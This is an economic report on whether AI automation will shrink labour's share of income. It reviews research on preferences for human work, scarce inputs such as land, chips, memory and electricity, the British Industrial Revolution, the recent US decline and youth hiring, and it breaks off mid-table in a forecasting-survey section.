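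Other evidence is mixed. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many experiments in which people liked the same painting or piece of music less after hearing that a machine had made it. *Struggle Premium* (2026) reports a survey in which 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, though they did not have to spend any money. In a market experiment reported in *Creative destruction* (2026), buyers were willing to pay 6.8 cents more for AI-designed games than for human-designed ones when they did not know who had made them, and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference that was not statistically significant. A preference for human work may be strong for art and absent for a cheap game. None of these studies tested nursing or teaching, which employ far more people than art and games do.

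A survey by James Riley and Simon Friis covers a wider range of work. According to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, they asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. Respondents accepted automating about 30 percent of the occupations with today's AI, and 58 percent if AI became better and cheaper than people. Much of their resistance was therefore to AI that performs worse or costs more than people. They still did not accept automation in about 42 percent of occupations, but they did not have to pay the extra cost of keeping people in those jobs.

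Trammell sets out a strong theoretical case for human work, and then argues against it, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Let *K* be the amount of machine-made goods each person consumes and *L* the amount of human-made goods. Suppose satisfaction is

*u* = 10 × (1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human-made ones, and people can live without human-made goods. But each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before, and prices depend on how much the last unit adds. With *L* fixed at 1, labor's share of spending rises from 9 percent when *K* is 1 to 52 percent when *K* is 5 and 99 percent when *K* is 10. Even a mild taste for human work can give labor nearly all income if machine-made goods become plentiful enough.

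He thinks new products will prevent this. A Mongolian economist in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people came to want cars and phones. If the formula is changed so that inventions raise the limit on satisfaction from machine-made goods in step with their quantity, labor's share falls instead of rising. It drops from 50 to 9 to 1 percent as the limit and the quantity both grow from 1 to 10 to 100.

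A concert also takes up an evening that the listener could spend on something else, so as machine entertainment improves, even a free concert may not be worth attending. Trammell lists other things that could take a growing share of spending, such as natural resources and military equipment.

Imas and Trammell both cite Joachim Hubmer's research, which found that at any given time, richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods and services. Yet labor's share of income has fallen as the country has become richer. Imas takes the spending of today's rich as a guide to the future, because they already have machine-made alternatives and still choose human work. Trammell commented on Imas's essay that the rich of the Middle Ages also spent more on performers than the poor did, and people now spend almost nothing on them despite being far richer. Hubmer's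 data fit Trammell's view better, but they provide little evidence about a world where ordinary goods cost almost nothing.

Imas and Trammell disagree partly because they measure different sectors. Trammell notes that arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American GDP, and wages there less than 0.6 percent. Imas counts education, care, hospitality and similar services, which employ nearly 50 million Americans. Trammell's figure is surely too small, since many patients value the nurse as well as the treatment, but Imas's is too large because those jobs include much paperwork, cleaning and scheduling that nobody needs a person to do. Imas expects much of that work to be automated, but thinks the human part will become more valuable.

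Imas accepts that labor's share of income may fall and argues only that it will not shrink to nothing. If machines do everything else, total wages equal what people spend on human work, leaving aside the land and equipment that this work needs. If capital owners save half their income and spend a fifth of the rest on human services, and workers spend a fifth of their pay on those services, labor's share is about 11 percent. To keep it at 60 percent, people would have to spend 60 cents of every dollar of income on human work.

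Buyers also have limited time. If 5 people in a group of 100 own all the capital and the other 95 each sell 20 hours of personal attention a week, each owner would have to buy 380 hours of attention in a 168-hour week. Tailors and cooks can work while the customer is elsewhere, and workers can buy from one another, but the money still has to come from the owners originally. A large relational sector therefore needs many people with capital income or government transfers. Imas says his argument works best in rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the transition, and he is more worried about countries that depend on making cheap goods for rich ones. Even in rich countries, a few stars could take most of the pay.

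Imas's argument would be wrong if buyers chose clearly labeled machines for care and teaching as readily as they chose AI-designed games. It would also be wrong if people kept buying some human services but spent a shrinking share of their income on them, though this would be harder to notice. Surveys cannot settle this, so the evidence has to come from spending by households that can afford both human and machine services.

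### New kinds of expertise

AI can also raise the pay of people who work with it. Jones recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car does the whole job.

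Whether workers gain depends on which part of the job machines take over. Autor and Thompson compare two clerical jobs that computers changed over the past 40 years. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving clerks with the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do what remained, so accounting clerks' wages rose 39 percent while their numbers fell 32 percent. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the hard work of tracking stock and calculating prices, leaving the counting and shelving. Almost anyone could do that, so employment rose 175 percent and wages fell 13 percent.

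"Gained" and "lost" must therefore refer to pay. Accounting clerks who kept their jobs did well, but many others had to find different work. Thousands of people found work as inventory clerks, at lower wages.

Autor and Thompson find the same pattern in 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measure expertise by how specialized the words in a job's task descriptions are. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation (a measure of spread), its wages rose by 18 percent. This explains wage differences between workers well but is less informative about labor's share of all income, which could fall even while some experts earned more.

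Autor and Thompson base their case for labor as a whole on new occupations. About 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940, and new technology created jobs for aircraft crews and geneticists. They reject the idea that the amount of expertise left to develop is fixed, but they acknowledge that the gains often go to people other than those who lost work. Few displaced factory workers, for example, became programmers.

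AI may weaken this source of new work. Before modern AI, programmers had to spell out every step of a task, which protected skills people use but cannot explain, such as judging whether an argument is convincing. AI can learn many of these skills from examples. Autor and Thompson point to chess, where teams of people and computers briefly beat either playing alone, until computers improved so much that the human partner no longer helped. Korinek and Suh's objection that new jobs only recombine old skills also applies.

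Autor and Thompson's second scenario is the extreme case, in which human labor has no scarcity value. The protection their framework describes then disappears, since it depends on some tasks remaining for people to do. Autor and Thompson doubt that the owners of the machines would share the income out of generosity, noting that slavery persisted for more than 150 years after the invention of the power loom. They also think a country could reach a political crisis well before labor lost all its value, if labor's share of income fell sharply within a decade or two.

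New expertise would not keep human work valuable if machines took over new occupations within a few years, before many people could earn a living from them. Another warning sign would be falling pay in jobs where AI had removed only the easy tasks, because the framework predicts that pay will rise there. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work in jobs broadly like today's in 2030, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050.

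## What stays scarce and who is paid for it

If machines do most of the work, income goes to the owners of things that machines cannot quickly make more of. Memory-chip makers can expand within a few years, but a new connection to the electricity grid can take a decade, and nobody can add land in central Tokyo. Who gets paid depends on which of these shortages is holding the economy back, and that can change.

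### When cheap goods make land more expensive

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows that when machines make goods cheaper, households will shift spending to housing, and landowners will collect the gains, only if total spending on machine-made goods falls. Lower prices do not guarantee that, because people may buy much more.

Song's model has three kinds of goods: automated goods, a good in fixed supply such as land for housing, and everything else. For every dollar that households spend on everything else, they spend a constant amount, *b*, on land. Adding up all households gives

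total land rent = *b* × (*M* − total spending on automated goods)

where *M* is all income that does not come from land.

Suppose the average household has $4,000 a month of such income and *b* is one half. It spends $2,000 on automated goods and $2,000 on everything else, including $1,000 on land. Landowners receive that $1,000, so the average household also receives $1,000 in land income, which a homeowner in effect pays to himself. Now suppose the price of automated goods falls by three quarters.

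| Automated goods the household buys | Spending on them | Spending on everything else | Land rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before, at the old price | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 times as many | $1,000 | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| 4 times as many | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 6 times as many | $3,000 | $1,000 | $500 |

If households buy only twice as many automated goods, landowners collect 50 percent more rent without having built or improved anything, but if households buy six times as many, they cut back on everything else and land rent halves. Even if automated goods became free, rent would rise to only $2,000.

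Whether land rent rises or falls as automated goods get cheaper depends on how quickly people tire of those goods. Rent rises if having 1 percent more of them lowers the value of the next one by more than 1 percent, and falls if the drop is smaller. In Song's simulation of a 100,000-fold rise in productivity, rent climbs from about 2.8 to 9.9 units when the drop is 1.8 percent, and falls from about 3.8 to almost nothing when it is 0.6 percent. Song did not fit these numbers to data, so they illustrate the two cases without showing which one to expect.

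In the model's example, a third of a household's claim on land comes from its share of land ownership, and two thirds from its share of the money left after everyone has bought automated goods. A household with an average amount left but no land can rent two thirds of an average home. If its wages collapse and it has only a tenth of the average left, it can rent about 7 percent of one, whether the average rent is $500 or $1,500. Falling behind other people's incomes reduces its access to land more than high land prices do. Dividing land ownership equally would usually make access more equal, but Song shows that it could do the opposite if the landowners had little other income.

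A weakness of the model is its assumption that only people use the fixed good. Machines also need land, electricity and memory chips, so rapid growth in demand for AI can raise the price of everything AI runs on, including things households want.

### Chips

The supply of AI chips is growing fast. Epoch AI (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the chips sold in a quarter have about twice the total computing power of those sold in the quarter nine months earlier. Even so, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted in a June 2026 interview with Imas and Trammell that Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier. He attributed this to smarter models making each chip more useful.

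The shortage continued into the autumn. According to a Korean news report (정 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*), rent for Nvidia's older H100 chip rose 22 percent in a month to $3.28 an hour in September, as companies that could not get newer chips rented old ones. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent from October (Scott 2026, *Nebius Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). These prices are noisy, though. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes 2026, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*).

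Chip makers, cloud companies and anyone who bought chips early gain from such a shortage. Whether they keep gaining depends on more than the number of chips. Song compares two cases:

- *Chips are one input among several.* People want a certain amount of automated goods, and better technology lets firms make that amount with fewer other inputs. The cost of making the goods shrinks, and the chips earn a constant share of that shrinking cost. In the simulation, their rent falls from 64 to almost zero, even though nobody makes any more chips.
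- *Chips limit total output.* People want more automated goods than the chips can produce, so they bid the price above the cost of production, and the chips' owners keep the difference. In the simulation, rent rises from 446 to 607, in an economy with total resources of 1,000.

A parking lot works the same way. It has the same number of spaces every day, but its owner can charge far more than the upkeep costs when it fills up, while competition from other lots pushes the price down to almost nothing when it is half empty. Trammell joked in the interview that Moore's law can be read as the value of computation halving every 18 months because people run out of uses for it.

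If chips become plentiful, the income goes to whoever owns what is scarce next. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) suggests that this could be "opportunities," meaning problems defined well enough for AI to attempt. Suppose AI solves 80 percent of the problems it attempts and each solution is worth $1, so an attempt is worth 80 cents on average. While chips are scarce, their owners get the 80 cents and the problems are free. When there are more chips than the problems require, some chips sit idle, computing earns nothing, and the owner of each problem gets the 80 cents. That owner might be a company that already has the customers, the data or the license.

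People can also create new opportunities by turning vague needs into tasks that AI can do and someone can check. If this costs 30 cents a task, entrepreneurs keep doing it until chips are scarce again and computing earns 50 cents. If it costs 90 cents, they stop, and computing earns nothing. All of this assumes AI can work alone. If each task still needs a person, perhaps because someone has to be legally responsible, the income goes to workers instead when there is a glut of chips.

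*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a different order of events. In its model, the share of income going to AI itself, as distinct from the hardware it runs on, may rise sharply for a while. Eventually the economy runs short of physical capital such as chips and robots, and the owners of that capital get nearly all the income. The size of the early rise depends on how much of the equipment built for people can be operated by AI. The paper and Garicano's model differ on whether hardware or work for it to do will run out first, and a shortage in 2026 cannot settle that.

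### Memory

AI data centers compete with phones and laptops for memory chips. The market researcher IDC estimates that long-term contracts and committed AI orders now take up about half of the world's memory capacity (reported in Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise 16.5 percent in 2027 to $682 and shipments to fall 12.6 percent, after a 14 percent fall in 2026 (reported in Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). If both 2027 forecasts are right, people will spend about 2 percent more on smartphones and get about 13 percent fewer.

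Buyers of cheap devices lose the most from the memory shortage. Hunt (2026) reported in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that memory costs are pushing affordable PCs off the market and that IDC expects no relief until late 2028. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, gave a similar date in Herbst (2026), *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*. Memory makers gain from the shortage. Amir (2026) reported in *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028* that Samsung's profits were rising even as it warned that the shortage could last until 2028.

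In Song's model, a boom in automated goods leaves households less to spend on the fixed good, so its price falls. Memory, by contrast, became more expensive because the AI boom increased demand for it. Manufacturers can build more factories, though, so their extra profit should last only as long as AI demand grows faster than they can build.

### Electricity

People can build more solar panels, turbines and power plants, but delivering the electricity to a particular place takes longer. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data center operating in September 2026, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers, about as much as 750,000 American homes use on average. An opinion article in Fair Observer argues that a county can receive only so much dependable power before the transmission system needs a decade of upgrades. Water rights in the American West and permitted land near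 existing power lines are also limited. The article predicts that income will move toward people who own "ground, water and electrical interconnection."

The argument is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece. However, a data center can build its own power plant, so the owner of a grid connection can charge it no more than the extra cost and delay of doing that. The connection also loses its scarcity value once the upgrades are finished, while a plot in a good location can keep its value for centuries.

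### Land

Landowners have gained at workers' expense before. Clark (2002), in *Land rental values and the agrarian economy*, estimated what land earned between 1500 and 1912 from the rents on farmland owned by English charities. Income shifted rapidly from workers to landowners around 1600 and again around 1800. The trend then reversed, and Clark (2010), in *The macroeconomic aggregates for England, 1209–2008*, found that real wages grew faster than output per person from the Industrial Revolution on.

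Whether land's share of income shrinks as an economy grows depends on how easily people can replace land with other things, such as taller buildings. *Land and Infinite Debt Rollover* (2025) shows that land's share of output goes to zero if the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs is above 1, and cites studies of real estate that suggest it is. But land can still be a large part of national wealth. In the United Kingdom, it accounted for £5 trillion of £9.8 trillion, according to figures from Brett Christophers quoted in ALAI's *Land and the rentier economy*.

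Housing also seems to have mattered more than machines in the recent rise of capital's share of income. The economist Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that the long-run rise, after depreciation, was concentrated in housing. *Most of the modern rise in the capital share is land*, a draft by land-reform advocates, attributes most of that rise to the land under the houses. It also cites contrary evidence that income moved to a few highly profitable "superstar" firms.

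Ordinary homeowners may gain little from the next rise in land prices. Trammell points out that the price of a median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people. He expects both to matter less after full automation. The very rich might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but he doubts they would want an ordinary house near Kansas City. Cheap, empty land could become valuable if solar panels and robot factories need enough of it. His view that location will matter less is debatable, since people may still want neighbors when they no longer need to live near a job. A government could tax gains in land value without reducing the amount of land.

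### Minerals and other natural resources

Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, estimate that income from energy, minerals, timber and farmland makes up less than 5 percent of world income, and recently about 3 percent. They leave out urban land because people can make more of it by building cities. The share has had no trend since 1970, although the world's population doubled and both labor and physical capital grew faster than resource use.

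Eden and Kuruc infer from this that the elasticity of substitution between natural resources and everything else is about 1, which would keep the resource share near 3 percent. They also note that supply limits differ by resource. Fossil fuels run out, while forests and fish regrow at a limited rate. Lithium can be recycled from the products that contain it, but the total amount is limited.

An automated economy could grow far beyond anything in their data. The table below uses their formula, starting from a resource share of 3 percent, to show what happens if capital and labor grow 10-fold or 100-fold while the supply of resources stays the same.

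| Elasticity of substitution | Resource share after 10-fold growth | Resource share after 100-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 76% |
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.3% |

If the elasticity is 0.5, owners of mines, oil fields and farmland eventually receive most of the income in the economy. Eden and Kuruc limit their estimate to populations near historical levels and say they would have to revisit it if the resource share started to rise. Today's small share is therefore good evidence that resources are not holding back the economy now, but weak evidence about whether they would in an economy with 100 times as many machines.

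### Attention and status

The supply of human attention grows only with the population, and the money paid for it goes to the people who give it. Status goods are even more limited, because machines can build more yachts but only one can be the longest in the world. Most of the money people spend competing for status would go to those who already own things like the best beach or the most famous painting.

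How much people can earn from their attention depends on what the rich want. In Patel's interview, Trammell argued that rich people who never tire of machine-made goods will save more than those who do, so in the long run they will own most of the wealth, and nearly all their spending will go to capital. Patel's example was Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors and dancers but leaves most of his wealth in Meta, which uses its money to build data centers. Imas replied that if the return on capital fell, the rich would have less reason to invest and would spend more on things like human services, though he added that the return on data centers is currently very high.

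## What has happened to labor's share so far

Britain's industrial revolution is the classic case of machines raising output long before they raised pay much. The economic historian Robert Allen named the delay after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent.

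| Period | Growth of output per worker, per year | Growth of real wage, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

By Allen's estimates, labor's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to around half in the middle of the nineteenth. Capital's share rose from 20 percent to more than 40 percent, and the annual return on capital from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent.

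### Why wages stalled and then recovered

Allen's explanation is a shortage of capital. New technology let each worker produce more, but only with more equipment, and for decades there was too little of it. The production function earlier in this report can illustrate this, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and an initial labor share of two thirds. Suppose an invention lets each worker do the work of one and a half. Before anyone builds more machines, output rises by 29 percent, the return on capital by 65 percent and the wage by only 10 percent, so labor's share falls to 57 percent. Once capital per worker has also grown by half, output and wages are both 50 percent above their original levels, and labor's share is back at two thirds.

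In Allen's model, savings come only from property income, so high profits during the pause in wage growth paid for the machines that ended it. This took a long time, as more capital per worker added only 0.13 percentage points a year to growth between 1800 and 1830, and 0.37 points in the following 30 years. Labor's share did not return to its late eighteenth-century level until about 1900. By then, many workers had also won the vote and the right to form unions.

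Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars, and the Corn Laws, which kept grain expensive until 1846. They credit cheap American grain for the later recovery. Allen sets these explanations aside because his model tracks the period well without them. That is a weak reason, since a model can fit the data and still leave out a real cause.

The recovery also depended on machines that needed workers, which AI and robots may not.

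Average wages also don't show what happened in particular trades. In the late eighteenth century, cheap machine-spun yarn made handloom weavers scarce and well paid, because weaving then limited how much cloth could be made. Newcomers crowded into the trade, and pay began to fall even before power looms were common. By the 1830s cotton handloom weavers earned less than half what they had earned at the start of the century. Their number peaked at roughly 250,000, and most had left the trade by 1850. The average wage recovered after 1840, too late to help many of the weavers.

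### The dispute over the British data

In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) accepts that workers' living standards lagged behind output but denies that labor's share of income fell. He first corrects the headline figures for 1780 to 1840, which show output per worker rising 46 percent and real wages rising 12 percent. Allen's method gives 39 percent for output per worker, and Allen's own cost-of-living index gives 18 percent for real wages, so the gap is smaller but still large.

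His main objection is to the prices Allen used. Suppose a weaver makes 20 yards of cloth worth a shilling each and earns 10 shillings, half the value of the cloth. A better loom lets him make 40 yards, the price of cloth falls by half, and he still earns 10 shillings. His share is still half, and his wage buys twice as much cloth, but if the price of bread hasn't changed, he can't buy any more of it. Living standards depend on the prices of what workers buy, but labor's share depends on the prices of what they make. Allen had to use consumer prices for both because nobody had yet estimated a price index for British output in these years.

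With the newer index, Crafts finds that labor's share rose from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860, while in Allen's figures it fell to 44.4 percent. Profits rose from 17 percent of income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but that gain came out of landowners' share. British export prices relative to import prices fell from an index of 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840, so foreign buyers of British cloth received part of the gains from the new machines.

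Economic historians also disagree about how much wages rose. Crafts reports that Gregory Clark estimates real earnings rose 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, while Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35 percent. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either estimate, and Allen rejects Clark's figures. Crafts thinks even slow wage growth was an achievement because Britain's population grew 1.13 percent a year between 1770 and 1820. He estimates that such fast population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier times.

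Crafts has the better case on labor's share because his price index is the right one for that calculation. The evidence for a pause in living standards is stronger. On his figures, output per worker grew about 1.6 times as much as real earnings between 1770 and 1840. Britain's experience is therefore weak evidence that new machines must shrink labor's share, but better evidence that workers can wait decades for the benefits while essentials stay expensive.

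### The American decline

Labor's share of income in the United States has fallen a long way, though the size and timing of the drop depend on the measure. The most widely quoted measure, which covers nonfarm businesses, peaked at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960, stayed mostly between 54 and 57 percent after 2010, and reached 53.7 percent in early 2026 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). It was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

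A broader measure is the pay and benefits of all employees as a share of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. This share fell from 58 percent in 1980 to 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*. It was 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half.

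Autor and Kausik, citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics, report that labor's share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. But 67.8 percent is higher than any value in the bureau's current nonfarm series, so subtracting 52.8 from it would not correctly measure the total decline. Their wage estimates use another series, from the Penn World Table, in which labor's share fell by only 0.1 percent a year between 1954 and 2019, or about 4 percentage points in total.

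There are several reasons why the measures disagree:

- *Self-employment.* A plumber who owns her business earns money from both her work and her tools. The bureau assumes that she earns the same hourly pay as employees in her sector and counts the rest as capital income. The broader measure counts none of her income as pay.
- *Coverage.* The bureau leaves out government, nonprofits and owner-occupied housing. Its nonfarm business sector makes up about 76 percent of GDP.
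- *Depreciation.* Part of output only replaces equipment that wears out, so it is nobody's income. Suppose output is 100, wages are 60 and depreciation is 10. Labor gets 60 percent of gross output and 67 percent of what remains after depreciation. If wages fall to 58 and depreciation rises to 15, labor's gross share falls while its net share rises to 68 percent. Computers, software and AI chips wear out or become obsolete quickly, so this matters more as firms buy more of them.
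- *Taxes on sales and imports.* These raise the value of output, but neither workers nor owners receive them. If a firm's output is worth 100, including 8 in such taxes, and wages are 55, labor's share is 55 percent. A new tariff that adds 2 to prices lowers it to 53.9 percent, although workers and owners still divide the same 92.

It is also uncertain when the decline began. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The broader measure was already at 58 percent in 1980, and Axios describes a marked fall since then.

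In Autor and Kausik's data for eleven other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, labor's share rose by an average of 0.06 percent a year between 1995 and 2021. The share may have fallen in some of these countries, but the average shows that modern technology has not automatically reduced it.

### Why the American share fell

Economists have proposed many causes, including automation, growing market power, globalization, weaker unions and an aging workforce. The mechanism for automation is clear in Axios's example of car factories, where robots now do work that once took scores of people, and the income goes to shareholders. As described earlier, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that after 1987 machines displaced workers faster and new tasks appeared more slowly.

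The international comparison suggests that automation is not the whole explanation, since Germany and Japan use more industrial robots per worker than the United States does. Most of the eleven countries are also more open to trade than the United States, which weakens the case for globalization as the main cause. Offshoring could still have done more damage where unions and job protections were weaker, because employers could more credibly threaten to move work abroad.

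Market power would fit a decline that was mainly American. It would also fit the rise in corporate profits from 7.2 percent of gross domestic income in 1980 to 11.7 percent in late 2025, a gain equal to about two thirds of what employees lost. But the rise in profits cannot show which explanation is right. Automation also raises profits, because shareholders own the robots. Lower interest rates raise them too, even if what workers get does not change, because companies pay less to lenders and keep more for shareholders.

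Changes in pay are more informative, because growing market power lowers wages, while automation that saves a lot of money can raise them. Axios reports that median household income, adjusted for inflation, was 39 percent higher in 2024 than in 1984. That is about 0.8 percent a year, well below the growth of output per hour, as one would expect if market power and automation were both at work.

Rognlie found that housing accounts for most of the long-run rise in capital's share of income in the whole economy. But housing cannot explain much of the fall in labor's share in the official business series, because that series excludes owner-occupied homes. The business series is therefore a better measure of what firms pay their workers, while whole-economy figures better show how income divides between people who work and people who own property.

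The cause of the decline in labor's share matters for predictions about AI. If automation caused most of the decline, AI could continue it. If market power did, stronger competition might reverse some of it, and the past decline is weaker evidence of what AI will do. The evidence supports a mixture of causes, but nobody has measured their proportions well.

### Young workers and hiring since 2025

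Most studies of AI's effect on jobs rank occupations by how much of their work AI could do, then check whether employment has changed more in the highly ranked ones. In a 2026 review of the most prominent studies, Brookings, an American research institute, called the evidence inconclusive.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the payroll company ADP, which cover enough workers to compare narrow age groups within occupations. Employment of young workers fell more in occupations with high AI exposure, while exposure made little difference for older workers. In an August 2026 follow-up, *No Widespread Displacement*, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers.

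The difference between age groups is good evidence against some explanations other than AI, such as a slump in the software industry, which should hurt experienced programmers as well as new ones. But firms often cut entry-level hiring first for reasons unrelated to AI, because hiring fewer people is easier than dismissing existing staff. Brookings lists other ways exposed occupations differ, including pandemic overhiring, suitability for remote work, and reliance on immigrants.

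Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) reached a different result using the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. They found that unemployment had risen less among workers in more exposed occupations, by several measures of exposure. The survey's sample is too small for reliable comparisons within narrow age groups. It also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never been hired has no occupation in the data. Young people could be struggling to enter exposed occupations without raising those occupations' recorded unemployment rates.

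The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Frank and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. These studies show that something else started the decline, but they do not rule out AI making it worse later, when models were much better.

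Evidence from other countries is also mixed. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no clear fall in total headcount. Hiring can fall without much immediate effect on headcount. If an occupation has 1,000 workers, and 100 leave and 100 join each year, a 10 percent cut in hiring reduces headcount by only 1 percent after a year. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider slowdown.

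None of these studies is an experiment, and their results depend on how researchers measure exposure. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on what AI could do but low on how much workers use it. The studies cover only existing jobs, so they leave out any new occupations that AI creates. They also measure employment, and calculating labor's share requires data on wages and output as well.

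### AI and the aggregate figures

Labor's share of income is at a record low, but most of the decline came before modern AI, and AI's effect on the share is not yet visible. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains also predate AI.

In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken tested whether AI had lowered labor's share. He expects AI agents to be near-perfect substitutes for some workers, which should lower labor's share as agents get cheaper. He removed taxes on production and imports from the official measure because tariff revenue had recently surged. By this adjusted measure, labor's share fell from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022, but did not fall between ChatGPT's release and the first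 quarter of 2026. Prakken acknowledges that the total could hide losses in particular industries.

His data end just before the sharp drop in the second quarter of 2026, but automation is a poor explanation for that drop. Labor's share changes by roughly the growth in hourly pay minus the growth in output per hour and in the prices firms receive. In the business sector that quarter, the annual rates were:

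2.4% (pay) − 1.2% (output per hour) − 7.4% (prices) = −6.2%

Labor's share fell about 1.5 percent over a single quarter, almost entirely because prices rose much faster than pay. If AI were rapidly replacing workers, output per hour should have jumped, but it grew slowly. AI may still have contributed to the price rise, since shortages of chips and memory raise prices and profits, but tariffs and other costs could also be responsible.

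The drop also looks smaller in later figures. September's data implied that labor's share of business output had fallen by about 3 percent in the year to the second quarter. By November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* series showed a fall of 1.8 percent over the same year, and 1.6 percent in the year to the third quarter. Output per hour grew by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, the same as its average rate since 1947, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

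An effect on young workers would be hard to see in these totals. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 make up 8 percent of employees, a fifth of them work in the most exposed jobs, and they earn 60 percent of average pay. If AI caused the whole 19 percent employment gap and nobody affected found other work, total pay would be 0.18 percent lower. With output unchanged, that would lower labor's share by about a tenth of a percentage point. The official figure changed by nine times as much between the first and second quarters of 2026.

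## How likely the scenario is

The intermediate scenario arrives only if five conditions all hold:

- *Ability.* AI and robots can do nearly all paid work. Otherwise the remaining tasks may become weak links that keep labor's share of income up.
- *Cost.* Machines do the work for less than people will accept.
- *Adoption.* Firms use the machines, and laws allow it.
- *Scarcity and ownership.* Land, energy and chips stay scarce, and their owners keep the income from them.
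- *Control.* People remain in charge of the machines.

If each condition had an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 33 percent. At 60 percent each, it would be 8 percent. The likelihood also depends on the date considered, because slow adoption may only postpone the scenario.

### A survey of forecasters

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the first three conditions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public to predict the American economy in 2030 and 2050. The AI experts worked at AI companies or policy institutes. The survey took about eight hours, and only 3 percent of the invited experts completed it. The economists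 who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers.

Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- *Slow progress.* AI handles about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
- *Moderate progress.* AI handles almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days. Robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
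- *Rapid progress.* AI outperforms every freelance programmer, call-center agent and bookkeeper, and runs companies as well as highly competent chief executives. Robots can fix the plumbing in any home in the world.

An ability counted only if AI was as reliable as a professional and cost no more in computing than the professional's 2025 salary for the same time. This settles only part of the cost condition because it leaves out the price of the robot. The scenarios also describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

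Respondents then estimated the chance that a panel of experts in 2030 would pick each scenario as the closest match. The table shows each group's average estimate.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
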